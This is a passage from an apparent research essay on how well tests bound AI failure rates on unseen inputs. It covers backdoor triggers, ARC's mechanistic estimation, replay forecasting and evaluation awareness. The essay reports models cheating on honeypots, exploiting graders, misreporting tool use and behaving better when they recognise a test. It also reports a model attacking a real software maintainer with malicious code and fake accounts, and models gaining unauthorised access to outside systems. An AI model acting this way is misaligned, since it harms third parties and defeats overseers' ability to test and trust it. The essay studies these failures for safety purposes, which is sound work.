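Suppose the model fails on a tested question once in 1,000 attempts, and the developer assumes that changing one word moves the failure rate by at most one percentage point. The failure rate on a version with five words changed is then at most 5.1%. Khan and colleagues prefer this approach to fitting a model to the tested cases and trusting its predictions elsewhere, which they say rests on a "strong and unverifiable assumption". But the slope, here one percentage point per word, is also an assumption, and choosing how to measure distance requires knowledge of the subject. They suggest trying several slopes to see how much the conclusion depends on the choice.

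No useful version of this assumption holds when a secret password triggers the failure. Changing one character of the password can change the failure rate from 1 to 0, so s must be at least 1 if distance is the number of characters changed. The bound for every untested input is then at least 1. Srivastava similarly points out that small changes to an input do not reveal the hash trigger.

Smoothness is more plausible for ordinary failures. Even the rewording that made a harmful answer 300 million times more likely in Angell and colleagues' tests raised its probability by only 0.0015. A slope of one percentage point per word easily allows for that increase, but it is far too loose for catastrophic failures, because changing a single word adds one percentage point to the bound.

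Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, use smoothness to compare whole distributions. They show that many existing bounds contain a term that can take any value when the supports do not match, because it depends on what would have been observed under the source distribution for inputs that it never produces. Their own bound pairs deployment inputs with nearby test inputs using *optimal transport*, a method that keeps the total distance between pairs small. The deployment error is at most the test error, plus a term for the distance between paired inputs and a term for the difference between their correct answers. This bound holds even when the supports do not overlap, but the distance term is multiplied by the model's slope, which a trigger makes very steep, and estimating the other term requires deployment examples with known correct answers.

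A developer could instead assume that the model belongs to a limited class. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, discuss a well-known bound of this kind by Ben-David and colleagues:

deployment error ≤ test error + d + λ.

Any two models in the class disagree at some rate on test inputs and at some rate on deployment inputs. The term d is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair of models. The term λ is the lowest sum of test error and deployment error that any single model in the class achieves. Neither term requires the test and deployment distributions to overlap, and d may be small if the class contains only very simple models.

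But suppose the class contains both a harmless model and a copy that misbehaves on a trigger. If the trigger never occurs in testing but appears in 1% of deployment inputs, the two models disagree on 1% of deployment inputs and on no test inputs. This makes d at least 0.01, so the bound again includes the share of untested inputs. Excluding every model with a trigger from the class would shrink d, but the *Sleeper Agents* experiments show that ordinary language models can contain triggers. The developer would need evidence besides the test results that this model has no trigger.

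The remaining option is to assume *invariance*, meaning that some feature of the inputs determines the model's behaviour in the same way in testing and deployment. This assumption makes the bounds for changes in the share of medical questions practical. If the model fails equally often on medical questions in both settings, the developer can use the ratio for medical questions as a whole, which was 3, instead of the enormous ratios for individual texts.

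Johansson and colleagues give an example in which invariance looks secure but fails completely. In a version adapted to chatbot requests, all the harmful requests in testing are rude and all the harmless ones are polite. In deployment, the harmful requests are polite and the harmless ones are rude. Half the requests are rude and half are harmful in both settings, so neither feature on its own shows any change. A model that refuses harmful requests and a model that refuses rude ones both get a perfect score in testing, so the test results can't distinguish them. In deployment, the first model is still always right, but the second is always wrong.

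Data from one setting can't confirm that invariance holds in another. Ulichney and Coston's version of the assumption is that patients with the same recorded features have the same chance of each outcome in both hospitals, and they note that it can't be tested directly with the data they use. Zhao and colleagues prove that if an agent can respond to the same recorded cue differently in deployment than in testing, the tests place no restriction on its behaviour in deployment. An agent can respond differently if it notices something the developer did not record.

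Recording more detail about each input makes invariance more plausible but overlap less plausible. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) describes this tension in studies that compare treated and untreated people. Adjusting for more characteristics makes the two groups more comparable, but those characteristics also come closer to predicting exactly who received the treatment. Tests of a language model can cover a coarse label such as "medical question", but the model may also respond to a date or a name in the question. If the developer records the entire text, the model has nothing else to respond to, but almost no long text from deployment will have appeared in the tests.

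## Whether examining a model's internals removes the dependence on sampled inputs

A developer who has a model's weights can examine them as well as run the model on inputs. The weights contain the whole computation, including any part that no test has activated. In the 2032 example, Hilton hopes that a method that reads the weights would find the date check as a branch in the computation. The developer could then remove that branch without having to write a convincing article from 2032.

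A method that examines a model's internals might calculate the failure probability under the input distribution D without running the model on samples from D, or it might reveal a harmful branch regardless of D. Only the second would help with never-sampled inputs, because even a perfect calculation of the failure probability returns zero if D gives zero probability to the inputs that trigger the branch.

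### Events that nobody can produce

Hilton's model with three neurons, which misbehaves only if all three fire at once, shows how the calculation could work. If each neuron fires on one input in a million, independently of the others, all three fire together on one input in 10¹⁸. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center uses the same numbers for a catastrophe detector with three conditions. A developer would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to see all three conditions met at once, but only about 3 million to measure the three rates separately.

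The three rates still come from samples, so the method works only if each neuron fires on some inputs from D. If no article in D activates the neuron that checks the president's name, its measured rate is zero and so is the product. The developer could still see from the weights that the three neurons firing together lead to harm, but would have to work out from the rest of the network whether that neuron can ever fire.

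Wu and Hilton give an example where a probability can be estimated without samples. Suppose a model outputs the 256-bit SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular hash, so red-teaming and importance sampling both fail. But the function behaves like a random one, so the probability of any particular hash is about 2⁻²⁵⁶, or 10⁻⁷⁷.

This estimate is reasonable for inputs that have nothing to do with the hash. An attacker can break that condition by choosing a long password, storing only its hash in the model, and making the model misbehave on any input whose hash matches. Someone who reads the weights could see the comparison but couldn't recover the password. The estimate would still be about 10⁻⁷⁷, although the attacker can trigger the failure at will. Finding the comparison would be a good reason not to release the model, even though the estimate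 would reassure the developer.

### A test on small language models

Wu and Hilton tested several estimation methods on three small models with one, two and four layers. All three were transformers, the type of network behind modern chatbots. The rare event was the model choosing a particular token, such as "tree", as the next one.

The researchers wrote eight input distributions, including hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python code, English words, Spanish words, and a line in which someone screams in capital letters. The inputs were 21 to 34 tokens long, and the tokens were independent of one another. For each model and distribution, the researchers chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they had measured with 2³² runs (about 4.3 billion). Each method could use about 2¹⁶ runs (65,536). They developed the methods on four of the distributions and tested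 them on the other four only once the methods were final. The results were similar on both sets of four.

A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ comes up about four times in 4.3 billion runs. Every target therefore had a positive probability under the distribution Wu and Hilton used to test it. The experiment shows how well the methods handle rare inputs, but it provides no evidence about never-sampled ones.

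Two of the methods use importance sampling, so they search for inputs that produce the target. One makes each token more or less likely according to how much it tends to raise the target's score, treating each position separately. The other takes a random walk through possible texts, changing one token at a time and favouring texts that give the target a high score, so it can find tokens that raise the score only in combination.

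The main activation-extrapolation method, *Quadratic Logit Decomposition*, never searches for such inputs. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs. For each one, record the 512 internal values that the network produces just before it turns them into a score for every token.
2. Rescale these values so that no two directions are correlated across the sample.
3. Find the direction in which the shortest step away from the average would make the model output the target.
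4. Split each set of values into a part *a*, which lies along this direction, and a part *b*, which contains everything else.
5. Combine every *a* with every *b*. This gives 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, artificial sets of internal values.
6. Report the share of these sets that would make the model output the target.

For any given *b*, the values of *a* that produce the target form a single interval. The method can therefore sort the *a* values and count the successes without checking 4.3 billion pairs. In Hilton's illustration, someone who has seen a red triangle and a blue circle can also consider blue triangles and red circles.

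The method assumes that *a* and *b* are independent. It works best if they contribute about equally to the event. In a simple case where they do, it needs roughly the square root of the number of samples that ordinary testing needs, or about 32,000 for a one-in-a-billion event. If *a* alone determines the outcome, the recombination doesn't reduce the number of samples needed.

### How the methods compared

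Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q against the true probability p with the formula

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4 and one ten times too low scores 6.7, so the formula penalises underestimates much more than overestimates. Wu and Hilton used the best single guess for all the targets in a test to represent ordinary sampling. They also included a crude form of activation extrapolation that fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

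| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess (ordinary sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Averaged over the eight distributions, importance sampling beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition at every model size, and both beat ordinary sampling. But Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better than the random walk on Spanish text with the four-layer model, scoring 1.77 against 2.19. The Alignment Research Center says in its summary of the experiment that more advanced sampling methods, which it did not try, might have done better still.

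When Wu and Hilton gave Quadratic Logit Decomposition many more samples, its loss fell but levelled off above that of importance sampling. They attribute this to the method's assumption that *a* and *b* are independent. Rescaling removes correlations between *a* and *b*, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, for instance if both tend to be extreme on the same inputs.

The loss Wu and Hilton used is infinite for an estimate of zero, so before scoring they adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object to this adjustment because a developer who needs an estimator does not know the true probabilities. They replace the loss with one that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

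Another proposed method starts with a population of a model's internal values, keeps the ones closest to producing the target, copies and slightly shifts the survivors, and repeats. If one in ten survives each round and the target appears after nine rounds, the estimated probability is 10⁻⁹. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method beat the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate.

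Importance sampling therefore no longer clearly performs best in this setting. But Parulekar and Liu's method shifts the survivors according to a probability distribution fitted to ordinary internal values, so its estimate is only as good as that fit. Both methods also examine only the last stage of the network, after nearly all of the computation. Hilton wants future methods to make much more use of the earlier layers, where a check on the date would be.

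### Correlations that are not in the model

Matolcsi thinks that even a complete understanding of the model would often leave the failure probability unknown. In his example, a model behaves catastrophically on prompts that are all at once extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. The developer runs 10,000 prompts and sees each of these extremes only twice. If the three properties are independent, the chance that a prompt has all of them is (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹².

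People who write extremely unkind prompts may well make them untrue and unnecessary too. If the three properties always occurred together, the probability would be 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher than if they were independent. This correlation depends on the people who write prompts, so the model's weights might contain no information about it. The same problem affects the three neurons, because multiplying their rates is correct only if their inputs vary independently.

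Matolcsi reports ARC's reply that an estimate only has to account for correlations the model itself has learned. He finds this reasonable for a model that plans to misbehave, but not for everyday failures, because a model usually has no information about how often users will provoke it by accident. If the model can search the web, the estimate also depends on what its searches will return.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the Alignment Research Center's more recent answer, which is to use samples to learn about the inputs but not about the model. In its example, the inputs follow a bell curve with a known width and an unknown centre. The developer estimates the centre from T sampled inputs, then calculates the model's average output over the whole curve. This is more accurate than running the model on the T inputs and averaging the results, but the squared error still shrinks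 only in proportion to 1/T. The accuracy also depends on the bell curve being the right shape, including in the tail, where there may be no samples.

Srivastava's theorem on evaluators who can look inside a model needs deployment samples too. The evaluator has a *probe*, a test on the model's internal values that signals whether the trigger is active. Let α₁ be the chance that the probe raises an alarm when the trigger is active, and α₀ the chance that it stays silent when the trigger is not. If triggers make up a share δ of deployment inputs, the share that sets off the alarm is

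q = α₁δ + (1 − α₀)(1 − δ).

The evaluator measures q and solves for δ:

δ = (q − 1 + α₀) / γ, where γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1.

For example, if α₁ is 0.9, α₀ is 0.99 and the probe raises an alarm on 1.5% of inputs, then about 0.56% of inputs contain the trigger. The number of samples needed is proportional to 1/γ² and to the inverse square of the acceptable error. Estimating the risk to within 0.001 takes on the order of a million samples here. If γ is zero, the alarm is unrelated to the trigger and no number of samples helps.

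In this theorem the samples come from deployment itself, so the evaluator doesn't have to infer anything about deployment from a different distribution. No such samples exist before release. An evaluator who has never seen the trigger take effect may also be unable to measure α₁.

### Why a model of the internals can become another set of inputs

In its early proposals, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) starts with a network's input distribution and approximates the distribution of internal values in each successive layer until it reaches the output. In ARC's essay on tail risk, Mark Xu explains why he considers this approach fundamentally flawed.

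The method discards information about how the network computed each value. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer computes the same function again and checks whether the two answers match. They always match, but if the function is too complicated for the method to analyze, it treats the answers as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of a match.

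Modelling all the layers together would fix this, but Xu shows that it creates a dilemma. If the method allows only combinations of internal values that some real input would produce, the model of the internals amounts to a distribution over inputs. The estimate is then the exact failure rate on that distribution, and it is positive only if the distribution contains an input on which the network fails.

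To see why this is a problem, take a function with N possible inputs. There is a 50% chance that it returns 0 on all of them and a 50% chance that it returns 1 on exactly one, and nobody can feasibly tell which is the case. A sensible estimate of the chance that a random input gives a 1 is

½ × 1/N = 1/(2N).

A method restricted to combinations that real inputs produce can't return this number. It can return a value above zero only if it includes the one input that gives a 1, if there is one, and finding that input is infeasible. It will therefore nearly always return zero, as a red team would.

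The alternative is to allow combinations that no real input produces. The method can then return 1/(2N), but it overestimates the risk for networks that check their own consistency. If a network would cause harm only when two copies of the same calculation disagreed, the method would report a risk even though no real input makes them disagree.

Xu suggests that an estimator could track only summary quantities of the internal values, such as averages and correlations, instead of a distribution over them. These quantities need not match any possible distribution. ARC's later work takes this approach.

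### The limits of exact calculation

No method can be both exact and fast for every network unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false. This follows from a type of logic puzzle called *3-SAT*, in which the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list. A typical clause is "x₁ is true, or x₃ is false, or x₄ is true". A network can be built to check whether its input solves a given puzzle. A fast method for calculating exactly how often a random input passes that check would also quickly determine whether the puzzle has a solution.

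3-SAT is *NP-complete*, which means a fast general method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists expect no such method exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

The difficulty of telling whether a puzzle has any solution is also what makes Xu's 1/(2N) example work.

ARC never aimed for exact answers. Xu estimates the share of choices that solve a random puzzle by treating the clauses as independent and multiplying together a factor of 7/8 for each one. In his example, which has three clauses and five variables, this gives (7/8)³, or 67%, but only 20 of the 32 possible choices (62.5%) solve the puzzle. The estimate is too high because every pair of clauses shares a variable with opposite signs, so no choice can violate two clauses at once. An estimator that accounted for this could correct the figure without trying any of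 the 32 choices.

### Matching the accuracy of sampling

Since 2025, ARC has organised its work around a conjecture called the *matching sampling principle*. The conjecture is that a *mechanistic* estimator, given a suitable explanation of a network's structure, can match or beat the accuracy of any estimate a developer could get by running the network on random inputs, in about the same time.

*Competing with sampling* states this more precisely. Ordinary sampling with 1/ε² runs has an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the network's output. The mechanistic estimator must match this error in comparable time, using an explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's size. An explanation could meet this requirement just by containing the answer, so the final version of the requirement is that one explanation must work on average across many randomly chosen questions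 about the network.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main rule is that an estimate must never rely on the assumption that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. Suppose a rough analysis predicts that a network with 30-bit inputs outputs 0 on average, and the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling would estimate the average output as 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further explanation would give 100/2³⁰, about one in ten million, because it would correct the prediction for only those 100 inputs. An estimate of 1 would require an explanation, based on the network's structure, of why the output is always 1.

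Under this rule, a million clean tests provide no evidence about the next input. That would prevent a deceptive model from gaining trust by behaving well in tests, but all the evidence of safety would then have to come from the explanation.

### Advice about hidden structure

The principle is only that a good explanation exists. Hilton concedes that for a *backdoor*, a trigger that someone has deliberately hidden in a model, an estimator may need "advice" that points it out. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code in reasonable time than from running it. If someone scrambled a model's weights in this way, reading them would be no better than testing the model.

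ARC proposes running an explaining algorithm alongside training to record each new structure as it forms in the weights. The algorithm would use no more than a fixed multiple of the computing power used for training. If it used the same amount as training, the total would double.

This requires a record of how training produced the weights. A regulator or customer who received only the finished model would not have one, and neither would a company that built on a model from elsewhere, where an attacker could have planted a backdoor.

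A full explanation of a model's behavior could do more than estimate a probability under D. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano argues that a developer who understood why a model's answers are accurate in training could predict when they will stop being accurate. If the explanation were that the model tells the truth only when it believes it is being trained, the developer would learn this without assigning the trigger any probability. This is the strongest reason to think that examining a model's internals could remove the dependence on sampled inputs, but nobody can yet produce such an explanation for a language model.

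### Results on random and trained networks

ARC's best results so far are for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The task is to estimate the network's average output when the inputs follow a standard bell curve in every dimension.

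Their method tracks *cumulants*, the kind of summary quantities Xu had suggested. The lowest-order cumulants are averages, and the next are variances and correlations. Higher ones measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. The method runs no inputs through the network. It starts with the cumulants of the input distribution, updates them at each layer, and reads off the average at the output.

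The team proved that, for a network with fixed depth, a large width n and polynomial activation functions, their best algorithm reaches a given small error about n times faster than sampling. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and a more common activation function, the algorithms beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The advantage was larger for rarer events. The team also used the estimates to train one network to imitate another. The Alignment Research Center has since launched a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve the algorithms.

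These results show that an estimator can work without samples, but it still needs a distribution of inputs. Here that distribution is a bell curve given as a formula, so it is known exactly and there is no deployment distribution it could differ from. A random network also has no date check or password that an estimator could miss.

Training creates the kind of structure that matters for safety, but it also breaks the method, because the estimator ignores high-order cumulants. It can do so in a random network, where the low-order cumulants contain most of the information, but in a trained network the high-order ones may be the largest. ARC first made a serious attempt at this problem using a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the final layer of weights is trained. By November 2025, ARC knew what advice such a network would need and believed it could learn this advice during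 training, but it was still working on how to turn the advice into an estimate.

*A Mike's-Eye View* (2026) points out that Matolcsi's critique came out before most of this progress. It also concedes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and giving it to an estimator as advice, and says that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

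Christiano says the programme depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a network does has an explanation. He thinks this is very likely, and if true, it would answer Matolcsi's doubt that anyone could ever estimate how often a chatbot would end a long reply with a particular threat. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. If the programme fails, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

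## How closely test inputs match deployment inputs for current models

Developers have to rely on tests until someone can fully explain a language model's behaviour. Since 2025, developers and outside testers have begun to measure how closely test inputs match users' inputs.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer that already runs a popular chatbot can test its next model on the conversations people had with the last one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI with four releases in the GPT-5 series. The method works as follows:

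1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Count how often each known kind occurs, and use that rate as the forecast for deployment.
5. After release, count again in real conversations and compare.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as writing sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use, and an AI grader labelled the replies. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. Their forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

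Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Even a crude forecast would correlate well, though, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every release. For GPT-5.4, assuming the same rates as the previous model worked about as well overall as replay. Replay was closer to the real rate for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average score was no better.

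Replay was more useful for the 11 kinds whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, and it beat the no-change assumption for eight of them. The researchers also compared replay with one of OpenAI's usual tests, which consists of prompts that had drawn bad replies from earlier models. In the 13 cases where the two methods could be compared and the rate had changed by that much, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 and the usual test in 7.

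The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. These inputs matched deployment, so any remaining error had to come from differences between the replay system and the live one. These differences caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, because users' conversations had changed little between the two models. The researchers think the main fault was a difference in how the two systems generated replies, and have since fixed it.

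Older conversations gave somewhat worse forecasts. Forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic. OpenAI notes that people who volunteer their chats may avoid sensitive subjects, and that the ways people use AI have changed since those chats were collected.

These results support the statistical view for common failures in ordinary chat. The mismatch between test and deployment inputs was small, and a developer can reduce it further by testing on more recent conversations.

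### What old conversations cannot contain

A replay of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million. Before looking at the data, Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour in more than about 0.003% of replies, and their audit found none above that rate. But misbehaviour just below that rate could still occur nearly 30,000 times in a billion replies. A larger replay would help because these inputs are rare. Williams and colleagues also suggest over-sampling the riskier conversations and correcting for it afterwards, as in importance sampling.

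The main study also left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from business accounts, coding agents, software that calls the model directly, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. OpenAI could replay some of this traffic with better software, but it has no permission to use the rest.

Coding agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files and websites that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk the harm the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, another AI model simulated the results of the agent's actions. At first, a judge based on GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only access to network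 services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A more capable judge might still notice differences.

Replaying past conversations cannot test a model in a situation that has never occurred. If a developer gives a new model the power to make payments, no earlier conversation will contain a chance to misuse that power. Like a beta test, replay misses later changes in who uses the model and how. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method can handle a sudden change in a model's capabilities.

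Replayed conversations are also always from the past, so Hilton's 2032 model would pass every replay until it was already misbehaving in deployment.

### How easily models recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. It matters here because a model could use signs of real use in an input as a trigger.

Williams and colleagues showed complete conversations with GPT-5.2 to a second copy of the model and asked it whether each was a test or real use. They also searched the first copy's reasoning for signs that it suspected an alignment test and for *metagaming*, which means reasoning about how someone will check or grade its work.

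| Conversations | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

The second copy usually went by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution".

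The table gives a rough density ratio, meaning how many times as often conversations look real in deployment as in tests. About 95% of real conversations looked real to the second copy, but only about one in 10,000 of the tests for scheming did. A model that misbehaved only in conversations that looked real to the second copy would therefore misbehave about 9,500 times as often in deployment as in those tests. None of the tests for cheating looked real, so the misbehaviour would never appear in them. For replayed conversations, the ratio is almost exactly 1.

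This calculation assumes that the model checks whether it is in a test and acts on its conclusion. The second copy gave an answer only because the researchers prompted it to. In the tests for scheming, the first copy mentioned a possible alignment test about a quarter of the time. The replayed conversations in this comparison were also GPT-5.2's own, so the results do not show whether a newer model would notice that a different model had written the earlier replies.

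### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

The blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports an experiment on whether models behave differently when told they are being tested. On a *honeypot*, a task that offers an easy opportunity to cheat, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

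The experiment used one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The added line may also have reminded the model how it ought to behave, whether or not it believed it was being tested. But another of peralice's results suggests the same thing. Fable 5.2 cheated on about 10% of runs across a set of honeypots, a third of the rate for Claude Opus 5.5, yet it still exploited weaknesses in the grading of an ordinary programming task.

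Some simple algebra shows why this matters for a failure probability. Let w be the share of test runs that the model recognises as tests, l its failure rate in those runs, and h its failure rate when it thinks the situation is real. The test then measures

w · l + (1 − w) · h.

Suppose Fable 5.2 recognised half of the unlabelled runs as tests and cheated in 7% of those. To produce the measured rate of 34%, it must have cheated in 61% of the other runs, which is the rate to expect in real use. If a model never fails when it recognises a test, its failure rate in real use, h, is the measured rate divided by 1 − w, where w is the share of tests it recognises. If it recognises 99% of tests, h is 100 times the measured rate. If it recognises all of them, the measured rate is zero whatever the value of h.

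Developers therefore need to know w and l, and they publish little about either. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for internal signs that the model was treating a situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. It found strong signs in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

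### An attack on a real person during a test

In July 2026 a model made the opposite mistake, treating a real person as part of a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst of these, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

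The model had described the maintainer as a simulated character. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested for AISI whether better information would have stopped the attack. They took a summary of the model's work until just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They let the model continue from there, while another AI system simulated the results of its actions.

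Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers instead asked it about the situation, it needed only about four additions to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. An explicit instruction not to attack had a much larger effect than the added evidence, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

In this experiment, the attack rate did not depend on how real the victim seemed, so ordinary tests can detect a failure like this without convincing the model that anything is real. However, the evidence comes only from cybersecurity tasks, and the model may have suspected that the follow-up runs were simulated.

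Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Newer Anthropic models rarely did so. Opus 5 tried in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none.

The improvement could come from better training or from the newer models recognising tests more often. The possibility of being in an alignment test appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, but much more often in the reasoning of the newer Anthropic models. AISI says it cannot confidently credit the improvement to training. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the cause. To settle the question,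 testers would need scenarios that the newer models do not recognise as tests, and those are becoming harder to build.

GPT-5.5 also made no attempts, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did not attempt an attack, the main reason given in their reasoning was a practical obstacle. For GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5 and the newer Anthropic models, the reason was mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. A model that refrains only because an attack is difficult may behave differently when it, or a successor, has an easier opportunity, and tests will not include that opportunity if nobody has anticipated it.

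A test can also overstate the danger when the model takes it for a simulation. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might have been more careful on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, partly because some models describe their situation as a simulation even when they are deployed.

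Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which such a belief was wrong. Claude models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected them to the open internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe.

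### What an outside reviewer concluded

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour generally, from context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in some situations. It argues that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, but claims only that the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is low. This distinction resembles that between the random-failure model and the trigger model, and Anthropic is similarly more confident about the kind that tests can find. The report's stated limitations include the possibilities that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes and that some context-dependent misalignment is harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

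METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

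The review was fairly brief, and METR based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact passages, but did neither.

Unlike a measured failure rate, the argument from limited capabilities also covers never-sampled inputs, because a model that cannot carry out a catastrophic plan cannot do so even when it sees a trigger. But the developer has to show that the model is not hiding its abilities during tests, which is why Anthropic's first claim in the report is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The argument also gets weaker as models become more capable. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

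## Whether a system can refuse unfamiliar inputs instead of predicting its behaviour on them

A developer who cannot predict how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs can have the system decline to answer them. The developer then needs to bound the failure rate only on the inputs the system accepts. Refusal is useful only if the system detects the inputs it should refuse and still accepts most of the others.

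Classifiers that can abstain date to work on character recognition in the 1950s, but nearly all the theory about them assumed that deployment inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) gave the first general guarantee for deployment inputs that may differ from the training inputs in any way. Their examples include a system trained on lung scans from before 2019, which contain no signs of COVID-19, and an explicit-image filter that spammers keep trying to evade.

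### PQ learning

Their framework is called *PQ learning*. P is the training distribution, which plays the part of the sampling distribution, and Q is the deployment distribution. The learner receives n inputs from P with correct labels and n inputs from Q without labels. It produces a classifier and a set of inputs on which to use it, and abstains on all other inputs. With high probability, two rates must both be small:

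- the error on Q, which is the share of deployment inputs that the system accepts and labels wrongly
- the rejection rate on P, which is the share of inputs from P that the system refuses.

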